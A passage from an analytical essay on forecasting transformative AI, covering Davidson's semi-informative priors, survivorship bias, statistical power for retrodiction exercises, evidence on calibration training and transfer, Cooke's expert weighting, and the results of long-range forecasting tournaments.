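His central value for N is 300. The chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is then 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

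Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If such a field has a 25 percent chance of succeeding within 100 years, N is about 300. If it has a 50 percent chance within 50 years, N is about 50 and the forecast for 2036 rises to 12 percent. About one in 170 famous unsolved mathematical conjectures is resolved each year, which gives a forecast of 6.4 percent. Davidson also considers developments that transformed work and society. Assuming there have been two, he puts N at 130 or more, so the forecast is at most 7.7 percent. If the attempt to automate thinking is dated from 1650 instead of 1956, the central estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.3 percent.

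The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have been growing fast, so counting either one instead of years puts more trials into the near future. This makes the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 two to four times as high. Davidson averages over several versions to get an overall estimate of 8 percent, and he considers anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

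A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, objects that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI would be. Davidson argues that his results depend mainly on how much total effort AGI is likely to need, so the method doesn't require research to come in separate trials.

A bigger limitation is that the method does not account for how close AGI seems to be. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the formula with N = 300 gives a 2.6 percent (10/379) chance that it will arrive in the following ten years. Six more years without AGI would have lowered the chance of AGI by 2036, even though AI systems improved greatly in that time. Davidson lists this among the method's weaknesses and intends the result as a starting point that other evidence can change.

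### What a list of winners teaches

Davidson lists 11 major achievements of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years, as part of the evidence for his most relevant class. Taken at face value, this suggests a 50 percent chance of success within 75 years, so N is 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10 percent. But the list contains only fields that succeeded. Suppose that for each of them, another field worked just as long towards an equally ambitious goal without success. Then only a quarter of the fields would have succeeded after 75 years, N would rise to 226, and the forecast would fall to 5 percent. Davidson is aware of this problem and tried to correct for it in his cautious estimate.

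A practice set made up of electricity and computing would have severe survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) calls these perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies so far. Participants would learn from them that promising technologies succeed. Someone who gave every candidate a 90 percent chance of success would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on a set of successes, but a much worse 0.65 if only one candidate in five succeeded.

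Any list of general-purpose technologies is biased toward successes, because historians add a technology only after it has spread. According to Bekar and colleagues, the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990. A fair practice set would include hydrogen fuel cells, a stalled candidate they also mention. Fuel cells had many of the traits of a general-purpose technology, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide use.

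An organiser could match each success with a technology that looked about as promising at the time but failed or took much longer.

- **Airships.** The German airship Graf Zeppelin flew round the world in 1929, and airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic for years before aeroplanes offered a regular service. The designers of the Empire State Building even planned a mooring mast for them. After the Hindenburg burned in 1937, killing 36 people, the passenger business collapsed. The natural match is the long-distance passenger aeroplane, seen from 1929.
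- **Supersonic passenger flight.** AI Impacts found that airspeed records rose by about 129 miles per hour a year after 1956, so a forecaster in 1968 could easily have expected much faster airliners. More than a dozen airlines had taken options to buy Concorde, but only 14 entered service, with two airlines, and the last one retired in 2003. The Boeing 747, which first flew in the same year as Concorde, was slower and much cheaper per passenger. Boeing built more than 1,500 of them.
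- **The videophone.** AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling a service in Pittsburgh in 1970, but few customers wanted it. Video calls became common decades later, over the internet. The push-button telephone, which AT&T launched at almost the same time, spread widely. The videophone is a useful case of delay, since a forecast of its eventual success would have been right and still have ruined an investor.

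These cases are better for teaching than for testing, because most participants know what happened to Concorde. They are also famous for failing, so choosing them relies on hindsight as much as choosing electricity does. For a test, an organiser could draw all the candidates from one source of the period, such as the machines described in an engineering journal.

Matching each success with one failure also hides the base rate, because half of the technologies in the set then succeed, whatever the real proportion was. Participants may learn to start from 50 percent. If only one real candidate in five succeeds, always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 20 percent gives 0.16 (lower is better). Matched pairs are good for learning what distinguishes successes from failures, but participants should learn base rates from a set with the original proportions.

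### Who chooses the class?

Forecasters who take the outside view start from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. This often works well for projects. Someone renovating a kitchen will usually get a better estimate by asking how long other people's kitchens took than by adding up the steps in her own plan, because plans leave out the things that go wrong. Hanson has argued for taking the outside view on AI too. Detailed stories about how AI will develop are easy to invent and hard to check, so he prefers to look at earlier changes of comparable size, which for him are the growth eras.

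Yudkowsky, who debated AI with Hanson in 2008, has complained that people pick the reference class that suits them. A person who expects gradual change compares AI with ordinary inventions, and a person who expects an explosion compares it with the appearance of human intelligence. Both can claim to be taking the outside view and ignore each other's arguments. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, such as a student's next essay, but not for something as new as a machine smarter than people.

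In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps in technological progress and later helped write *AI 2027*, proposed that forecasters stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had come to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions, and distrusting conclusions that sound strange. Evidence that one of these methods works doesn't show that the others do.

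That advice is easy to follow, but it doesn't settle which reference class to use. Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest where the choice changes the answer a lot, as it does here. Davidson partly addresses this by using several classes, saying how relevant he finds each, and letting readers change the weights. Retrodiction could go further by testing how people choose. Participants could read the dossier on factory power in 1900 and, before making a forecast, write down which earlier technologies they would compare electric motors with, and why. After many such cases, an organiser could check whether people who averaged several classes did better than those who relied on a favourite.

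### How many transitions are enough?

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether one method's average Brier score is better than another's by 0.02, for example 0.18 against 0.20. Assume that the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual standard for such a test is a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (statisticians call this 80 percent power). The number of independent questions needed is

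n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many questions.

It might seem easy to write 20 questions about each of 20 transitions and get 400. But a forecaster who is too optimistic about electric motors will be wrong about their share in 1909, their share in 1919 and the year they pass half. If the differences between the two methods have a correlation of 0.3 within each transition, the 400 questions are worth only

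400 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 60

independent ones. With 60, the chance of detecting the difference of 0.02 is about 18 percent. The test could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.054 or more.

Writing more questions about the same transitions hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of questions about one transition provides no more evidence than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions, so the organiser needs at least 132 transitions. The 24 general-purpose technologies could provide the equivalent of at most 80 independent questions, and Hanson's two changes of era could provide the equivalent of fewer than seven.

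Spreading the questions over more transitions helps much more. Five questions on each of 80 transitions give about as much information as 180 independent questions, and two on each of 200 give about as much as 310. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the organiser should estimate it from a trial run. If it were 0.1, the questions on the original 20 transitions would give about as much information as 140 independent ones.

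The great transitions most like transformative AI are too few to test anyone's skill. An organiser who wants a statistical test has to use many ordinary technologies, such as machine tools, farm equipment and household appliances, including ones that failed. The great transitions can still help people think about how large the effects of AI might be, and they make good exercises, but scores on them mostly reflect luck.

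### Could it have gone differently?

A historian might object that the actual outcome is a poor standard for judging forecasts, however many questions there are. Gilman (2026), in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, argues that every historical outcome results from deep structural forces, people's choices and accidents, so history would turn out differently if it ran again. Historians who know the ending tend to make it look inevitable, and forecasters who extend trends make a similar mistake about the future. On this view, each transition in the practice set is one of many courses events could have taken, and a participant whose forecast matches it may only have been lucky.

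The objection is right about single cases. Suppose motors would have passed half of factory power by 1919 in 60 out of 100 reruns of history. One forecaster says 60 percent and another says 90. Motors did pass half, so the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.16. Over all 100 reruns, the first would do better, averaging 0.24 against 0.33.

An organiser can't rerun the spread of electric motors but can use many different transitions. If the second forecaster is equally overconfident on all of them, about 84 independent cases like this one would usually be enough to show it. Contingency makes scores noisier but doesn't favour either forecaster in the long run, so it is a reason to ask for probabilities and use many cases. Gilman prefers scenarios that explore a range of possible futures. These may prepare people for surprises, but nobody can score them without probabilities.

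However, this reply holds only if the accidents in different transitions are independent, and some affected many technologies at once. The two world wars changed the course of aviation, radio, nuclear power and computing. A forecaster whose methods happen to suit a century with two world wars might do well on all four, and adding more technologies from the same decades would not reveal the problem.

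Gilman describes how American social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s identified forces that they thought had made the West modern, and assumed that the same forces would lead every other country to the same outcome. Their cases all came from one course of events. An organiser can reduce the risk of repeating this mistake by choosing transitions from several centuries and from countries that had little contact with each other, though few such countries remained after about 1850.

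## Does practice on resolved questions improve forecasters?

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether practising on past technology transitions makes people better at forecasting new ones. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other material, mainly general-knowledge quizzes and questions about current world affairs. Participants often improved, but most of the gain came from an hour of instruction or from a first report on their performance. There is little sign that people keep improving as they answer more questions.

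### Calibration drills

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 24 people either three or 11 sets of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each set, each person saw how her stated probabilities compared with the share of her answers that were right. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, even for those who did 11 sets. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

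Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) take the speed of this learning as a sign that people had simply adjusted the probabilities they stated. Someone who finds that she is right 75 percent of the time when she says 90 percent can say 75 percent from then on. This improves her calibration but doesn't help her tell which of her answers are wrong.

A follow-up supports this reading and shows that the effect of training lasted. In *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people three to twelve months later, on 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. Their stated probabilities typically differed from the share they got right by about 7 percentage points, compared with 11 points for a group of 12 untrained people. When they claimed to be certain, trained people were wrong 4 percent of the time and untrained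 people 15 percent.

However, the trained people got about two thirds of the answers right both at the end of their training and in the test, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect that they were lucky to get a test of the same difficulty. When the questions got easier or harder, trained people's confidence moved only 30 percent as far as their accuracy did, which was no better than the 37 percent for untrained people. Someone who practises on questions harder or easier than her real ones could therefore learn the wrong adjustment.

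In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours and includes about 200 practice questions. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that should have contained a city's population 90 percent of the time. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and better afterwards. In the other task, they judged true-or-false statements about city populations. They were underconfident on this task before the course and even more so afterwards. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely than others to improve on the other. The study had no control group, but the opposite results on the two tasks suggest that the course mostly taught people to be less confident.

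That can still be worth learning, since forecasts of dates and prices are often given as ranges. But people can learn it from trivia questions in an afternoon, so teaching it is a poor reason to build a collection of technology transitions.

### An hour of instruction

The best evidence about forecasting itself comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Each year the organisers asked 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) analysed all four years. The team had randomly assigned volunteers to take either no course or one lasting less than an hour, which covered base rates, revising forecasts as evidence arrives, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common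 biases.

Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained forecasters every year, by between 6 and 12 percent. In the first year, they averaged about 0.19 and untrained forecasters about 0.21 on the scale used so far. (Chang and colleagues report 0.38 and 0.42 because they use the doubled version of the score.) The gain is small but impressive for an hour of training, and the forecasters were answering real questions about the future.

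It is less clear what the course needs to contain. In the first year, one group learned about probability and a second learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and both improved by about the same amount. The control group took no course, so some of the benefit could come from any course that makes people think harder about their forecasts. Trained forecasters didn't put in more hours, at least in the fourth year, when they reported 3.7 hours a week and untrained forecasters reported 4.1.

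In that year, trained forecasters could also tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used. Only one principle, comparing the question with a class of similar cases, was associated with significantly better scores. This somewhat supports teaching people to choose reference classes, but forecasters chose when to use the principle and may have used it on questions where a good base rate was easy to find.

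### What a year of experience added

Many volunteers came back for another year and stayed in the same group, which makes it possible to compare instruction with experience. The table gives average Brier scores on the doubled scale, where lower is better.

| | Untrained newcomers | Untrained veterans | Trained newcomers | Trained veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
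| Year 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Veterans had made dozens of forecasts and could see how they had scored, yet they did no better than newcomers. The second-year data are extensive enough to make it unlikely that a year's experience helped untrained forecasters by more than about half as much as the course did.

The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because veterans chose to return. The project also moved the top 2 percent of forecasters into a separate elite group, which makes the veterans' average score slightly worse, and some of the third year's newcomers came from rival teams and may already have had experience. Live tournaments also give slow feedback. A forecaster may wait months for a result, and by then she has forgotten why she said 30 percent. With Pastcasting she gets the result within a minute, so it might still help where a year of live forecasting did not. The tournament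 data can't show whether the early user was right to doubt that Pastcasting taught him more than ordinary forecasting.

Chang and colleagues report a benefit from what they call targeted practice. They measured it by how many forecasts a person made on each question, and people who made more were more accurate. But forecasting the same question again usually means updating as news comes in, and an event is easier to forecast a week away than six months away. People who update often may also be keener or more careful to begin with. A pastcaster makes one forecast from a fixed vantage date, so this result is weak evidence about whether she will improve.

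### Better judgement or better timing?

The benefit of instruction is also disputed. Volunteers in the tournaments could choose which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model designed to separate a forecaster's ability from these choices. Once they controlled for the choices, the effects of training and of working in teams mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

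In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies on behalf of the Good Judgment Project that the skills an accurate forecaster needs include choosing questions and timing forecasts well. She proposes working with the critics to settle the matter in a new tournament where everyone answers the same questions within the same period. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania lists her proposal as funded.

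Chang and colleagues partly allowed for the choice of questions by comparing each score with the average for the same question, but this doesn't correct for when people answered. They averaged a person's score over the days on which she had a forecast in place, so someone who first answered a week before the deadline was scored only on the last week, when forecasting is easiest.

Mellers has a good point about analysts who can choose what to work on and when to revise it, but the critics' question matters more for retrodiction. Everyone in a pastcasting exercise can get the same question with the same vantage date, and someone forecasting transformative AI can't wait until the week before it arrives. If instruction mainly helped people pick easier questions or answer later, it would help with neither task.

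### Why one outcome teaches so little

Experience may have added so little because outcomes are noisy. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to each of ten independent events, and 30 percent is exactly right every time. The share that happens has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points. There is a 30 percent chance that fewer than two or more than four of the ten events will happen, and she may then change a habit that was perfectly good.

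A forecaster learns even less from a single outcome. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that it takes many questions to distinguish a good forecast of 70 percent from a poor one of 60 percent. If she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right and the event then happens, her confidence in the 70 percent figure rises, by Bayes' theorem, from 50 percent to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 54 percent. She would need about 180 independent questions of the same kind to distinguish the two with the usual error rates.

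A forecaster can also easily learn the wrong lesson from a single outcome, which doesn't show whether her forecast was reasonable. If she gave electric motors a 20 percent chance of supplying more than half of factory power by 1919 and then learns that they did, she may decide to trust trends more. If her next case is Concorde, she may decide to trust them less.

Some people learn from outcomes. Kelly and Mandel mention weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who are very well calibrated and find out the results quickly. They also face similar questions repeatedly, so the noise can average out. Technology transitions offer far fewer questions, and the questions differ more from one another.

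### Training language models on resolved questions

A language model can practise on enough questions that the noise matters much less. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores each of the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For forecasting, the score can depend on how a resolved question turned out. *OracleProto* lists several such projects. One team trained a model on questions and outcomes from prediction markets, and another, which made OpenForecaster, built practice questions from a stored collection of news articles. *OracleProto* mentions these projects only in passing and gives no evidence of how much the training helps.

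Training on resolved questions can work even though each outcome is misleading by itself. Among questions where 30 percent is the right forecast, the event happens three times in ten. Training pushes the model's forecast up in those cases and down in the rest. Under a proper scoring rule, these pushes balance when the forecast is 30 percent. With 1,000 such questions, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 14 for 10 questions. A model can also make many separate forecasts on one question before training gives it any information about the answer, whereas a person can attempt a question only once without knowing the outcome.

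Researchers can now produce questions in bulk. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had language models write 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts in under a week, and kept the best 1,499. Other models later looked up the answers and got about 5 percent wrong. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, the average untrained volunteer answered about 59 questions and spent roughly 2.7 hours on each. At that pace, 1,499 questions would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. A forecaster who spent only ten minutes on each question would have to skip most of the research she is supposed to be practising.

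A model's improvement counts as learning to forecast only if it appears on questions that resolved after the model's training. On older questions, the training may just have made the model better at using outcomes it already remembered. The experiments on telling models to forget make this risk hard to dismiss.

Having many questions also doesn't solve the problem for technology. The questions that Bosse and colleagues generated all resolved within about three months, and most concerned politics, regulation, markets, courts or conflicts. They acknowledge that generating questions from the news favours current affairs over science and technology. A model trained on such questions would learn a lot about short-term government decisions but little about how factories change over twenty years. Models and people have the same few dozen past cases from which to learn about slow transitions.

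### Feedback on reasoning

If outcomes are so noisy, organisers might do better to give what psychologists call performance feedback, which summarises how a person has done over many answers, instead of outcome feedback, which gives the right answer. The people who did 11 sets of questions for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved from summaries of their calibration alone, without learning the answer to any question.

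*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback, in four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Kelly and Mandel cite it as one of several experiments in which performance feedback improved calibration. They describe the results for outcome feedback as more mixed. It helped in some experiments, in one of which adding performance feedback brought no further improvement. In others, it made people overcorrect, or left them more confident because the answers seemed obvious in hindsight.

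In pastcasting, participants learn the outcome after every question. An organiser can easily add performance feedback by showing them, after every 50 questions or so, how often the events they called 70 percent likely happened. But the calibration drills suggest that this mainly teaches people to shift their probabilities up or down.

Feedback on reasoning could teach forecasters more from each case than feedback on outcomes. After a single question, a reviewer can tell a forecaster that she ignored the base rate, or extended the growth of the 1890s without asking what might slow it down. A forecast can also score badly without a significant error in reasoning. When experts reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, they found such errors in fewer than one in five. A forecaster who learned only from the scores would have treated every bad forecast as a reason to change her methods.

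The reviewer has to know what good reasoning looks like, which is not obvious. The Good Judgment Project's later courses also taught political principles, such as working out what powerful people want. Forecasts that relied on these principles were no more accurate than others, so a reviewer who praised their use would have encouraged a habit that didn't help. Reviewers should review successes as well as failures, and should comment before they see the outcome because they are prone to hindsight bias. *OracleProto* reports that a system called Echo applies the same idea to language models by rewarding the forecasting process on events that haven't resolved yet.

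A trial could compare these methods. One group would practise on past technologies and see only the outcomes, a second would also get comments on their reasoning, and a third would take an hour's course with no practice. Everyone would then answer the same new questions from the same vantage dates. About 45 people per group would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between trained and untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's second year, if each person answered at least 30 questions. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the fourth year would require about 200 people per group.

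## Would skill at electrification or computing carry over to AI?

Even if a trial found that practice on old technologies makes people better at forecasting other old technologies, the improvement might not carry over to AI. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for improvement on one task that comes from practice on another. Nobody seems to have tested transfer for technology forecasts, but there is some evidence on each of several abilities they require: stating the right degree of confidence, choosing base rates, extending trends, judging how long a technology takes to spread, and recognising when a trend is about to break.

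### How far is AI from electrification?

Transfer gets harder as the new task becomes less like the old one. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), by psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, sorts the differences between tasks into nine dimensions. Three concern what a person has learned: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether it should make her faster, more accurate or better at choosing an approach; and how much she has to remember without a prompt. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, the people around her, and the medium, such as writing or speech.

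Practising on factory power is similar to forecasting AI on some of these dimensions, since both involve reading documents at a desk and typing in probabilities. But the subject is very different, the purpose changes from earning a score to informing a decision, and years may pass between the two. Organisers can't change the subject, but they can reduce how much forecasters have to remember. A checklist could, for example, ask what users would have to rearrange before they benefited from a new technology. Forecasters with that list wouldn't need to notice for themselves that a lesson about belts and shafts also applies to software.

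Psychologists disagree about how often distant transfer happens. Detterman (1993) argues that it hardly ever does, and cites Hegel's view that nobody has ever applied a lesson from history. He adds that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* mentions other researchers who think that transfer is everywhere if you know where to look.

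The largest body of evidence comes from programmes that try to improve general mental abilities. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* combined the results of earlier meta-analyses. Training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved performance on other memory tasks but had little or no effect on reasoning, speed or language. Chess, music and video games also had little or no effect on dissimilar skills. After corrections for placebo effects and publication bias, the average effect on dissimilar skills was zero. However, *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed one set of data on musical training and found a significant effect.

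These programmes are a poor match for retrodiction because they try to strengthen a general capacity, while retrodiction mostly teaches methods, such as asking how often similar projects succeeded, that people can learn without a better memory. The results are evidence against the hope that practice on old technologies will make people wiser in general, but much weaker evidence about whether a forecaster can carry over a particular method. Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for a single figure for all distant transfer.

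### Confidence in one subject and another

Calibration looks like the easiest part of the skill to transfer, since a 90 percent range means the same thing in every subject. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested this on 54 current and recent students of petroleum engineering in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*. The students answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. About half of them then received a report on their overconfidence, with advice on correcting it. Everyone took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

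Before the training, 42 percent of the trained group's ranges contained the answer. This rose to 59 percent on the second general-knowledge test but was only about 50 percent on the petroleum engineering test, where the untrained students did just as well. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the trained students did not recognise that the lesson applied to petroleum engineering, even though all three tests asked for ranges in the same way.

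The comparison is hard to interpret because 72 percent of the untrained students had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40 percent of the trained students. If that course helped with petroleum questions, the comparison would understate the benefit of the new training. Relative to their own first test, the trained students kept about half of their improvement when the subject changed, but the true figure could be anywhere from nothing to well over half.

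An organiser can remind people forecasting AI that their ranges for the old technologies were too narrow, so they may not need to notice the connection themselves.

### Do good answers show whom to trust?

Retrodiction scores might also help show whose forecasts of AI to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method based on a similar idea. An analyst who needs expert judgements, for example about a volcano or an ice sheet, also gives the experts calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. In one such question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The analyst scores the answers and gives the better scorers more weight on the target questions, which nobody can yet answer.

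The score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that an expert whose ranges were sound would miss as badly as this one did. If three out of ten answers fall outside her 90 percent ranges, that probability is about 7 percent. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, which excludes many of them. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 such studies were statistically accurate.

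Analysts can seldom check whether the score predicts accuracy on the target questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) points out that they turn to experts because nobody can observe the answer. Researchers therefore usually test the method on the calibration questions alone, using about 80 percent of them to set the weights and the rest to check the combined forecast. In the most recent count, from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two were equally good, that would happen about twice in ten million attempts.

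The weighted forecasts outperformed the equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, which more than offset their slightly worse average statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54). Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. Experts differed much more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some people are consistently better than their colleagues within a field.

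An earlier test by another researcher was less favourable: performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. That test left out one question at a time, and *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) shows why this is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80 percent chance, another always gives it 20 percent, and exactly half of the coin tosses come up heads. Both fit the record equally well, so the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the researcher removes one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68 percent. The researcher then tests this forecast on the tail she removed. The objection is sound, though much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators.

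Choosing the best experts also matters less than asking every expert for a full range and combining the ranges. In one analyst's comparison, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, while combining their full ranges with equal weights gave one about 1.13 times as large. On the salmonella question, where the true number was 200, the average of 48 middle estimates was 533. Combining the full ranges came very close to 200, with or without performance weights.

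The evidence so far comes from questions in the expert's own field. In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) found that weights based on questions from outside the field did about as well as weights based on relevant questions. Performance weights still beat equal weights on the combined score, though not on statistical accuracy. This might suggest that skill at stating ranges carries over between subjects, but the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and tests on the questions used to set the weights did not accurately predict performance on new questions from outside the field. Hemming and colleagues advise weighting all experts equally when analysts can't find relevant questions.

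Questions about electric motors are not relevant to forecasting AI in this sense, so an organiser would have little reason to give more weight to the AI timeline forecasts of people who were best at retrodicting factory power. Past questions about AI, such as how fast a benchmark score rose after 2020, would be a better basis for weights if participants don't remember the answers.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

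Arguments about whether anyone can forecast decades ahead mostly rest on anecdotes, as Open Philanthropy complains. The main exception is the set of long-range forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year questions resolved in 2022. Forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and how likely various borders were to change.

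People who had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons forecast the spread of those weapons better than other educated forecasters did. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. They also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, calls this long-range advantage the surprise finding.

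Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Whether expertise helps at long range evidently depends on the subject, so we can't infer from specialists' success with nuclear proliferation whether specialists can foresee AI.

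The nuclear result is also fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Three of the countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' lead depends heavily on the probabilities people gave those three. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and that the period turned out to be calm.

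One part of the skill that should carry over to any subject is the arithmetic of risk over time. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Someone who gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance in the next five years, and expects the same chance in each five-year period after that, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10 percent or more ended up below what this formula gives. They seem to have stuck too close to their first estimate. Practice on old technologies could correct this habit, but so could using the formula, although it doesn't help when the chance changes over time.

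A good record can also mislead when the event that matters most is rare. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. Had a nuclear war begun within the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the harsher logarithmic score for such questions. A practice set drawn from decades without an upheaval would reward people for expecting none and so prepare them poorly to recognise a break in a trend.

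### AI forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI have now resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions about world affairs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI. Four months of discussion did not much change either group's views.

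By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists had given it 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3 percent likely and specialists 8.6 percent.

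The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting elections, treaties and wars, mostly less than a year ahead. On AI, they did worse than people who knew the field. This is the closest the evidence comes to testing whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI, and the result is discouraging, though it rests on four closely related questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

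The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so the lesson is not simply to expect faster progress from every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, and both groups had expected at least 30 times as much. Someone trained on fast transitions might have done better on AI and worse on hydrogen. These forecasters lacked a way to tell which technologies would advance faster than they expected and which would advance more slowly.

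Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much better than a typical individual forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which somewhat favored the rules. Still, extending a trend requires the least transfer of skill, since the formula is the same for chips as for solar panels. But the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend, and for AI that choice can double the forecast, as it did with METR's time horizons.

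The institute's 2026 results suggest that the median expert still underestimates AI progress. Forecasters can learn from repeated errors in one direction, but this lesson comes from the record of AI forecasts, not from older technologies. It also mainly concerns what AI systems can do in tests. A forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still expect AI's economic effects too soon.

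The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust more. It found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, for AI or any other threat. This weakens the case for choosing advisers by retrodiction scores, because even accuracy on recent forecasts about related subjects didn't distinguish optimists from pessimists. But the test had little chance of finding a link, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. More of the questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative.

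### From the dynamo to the computer

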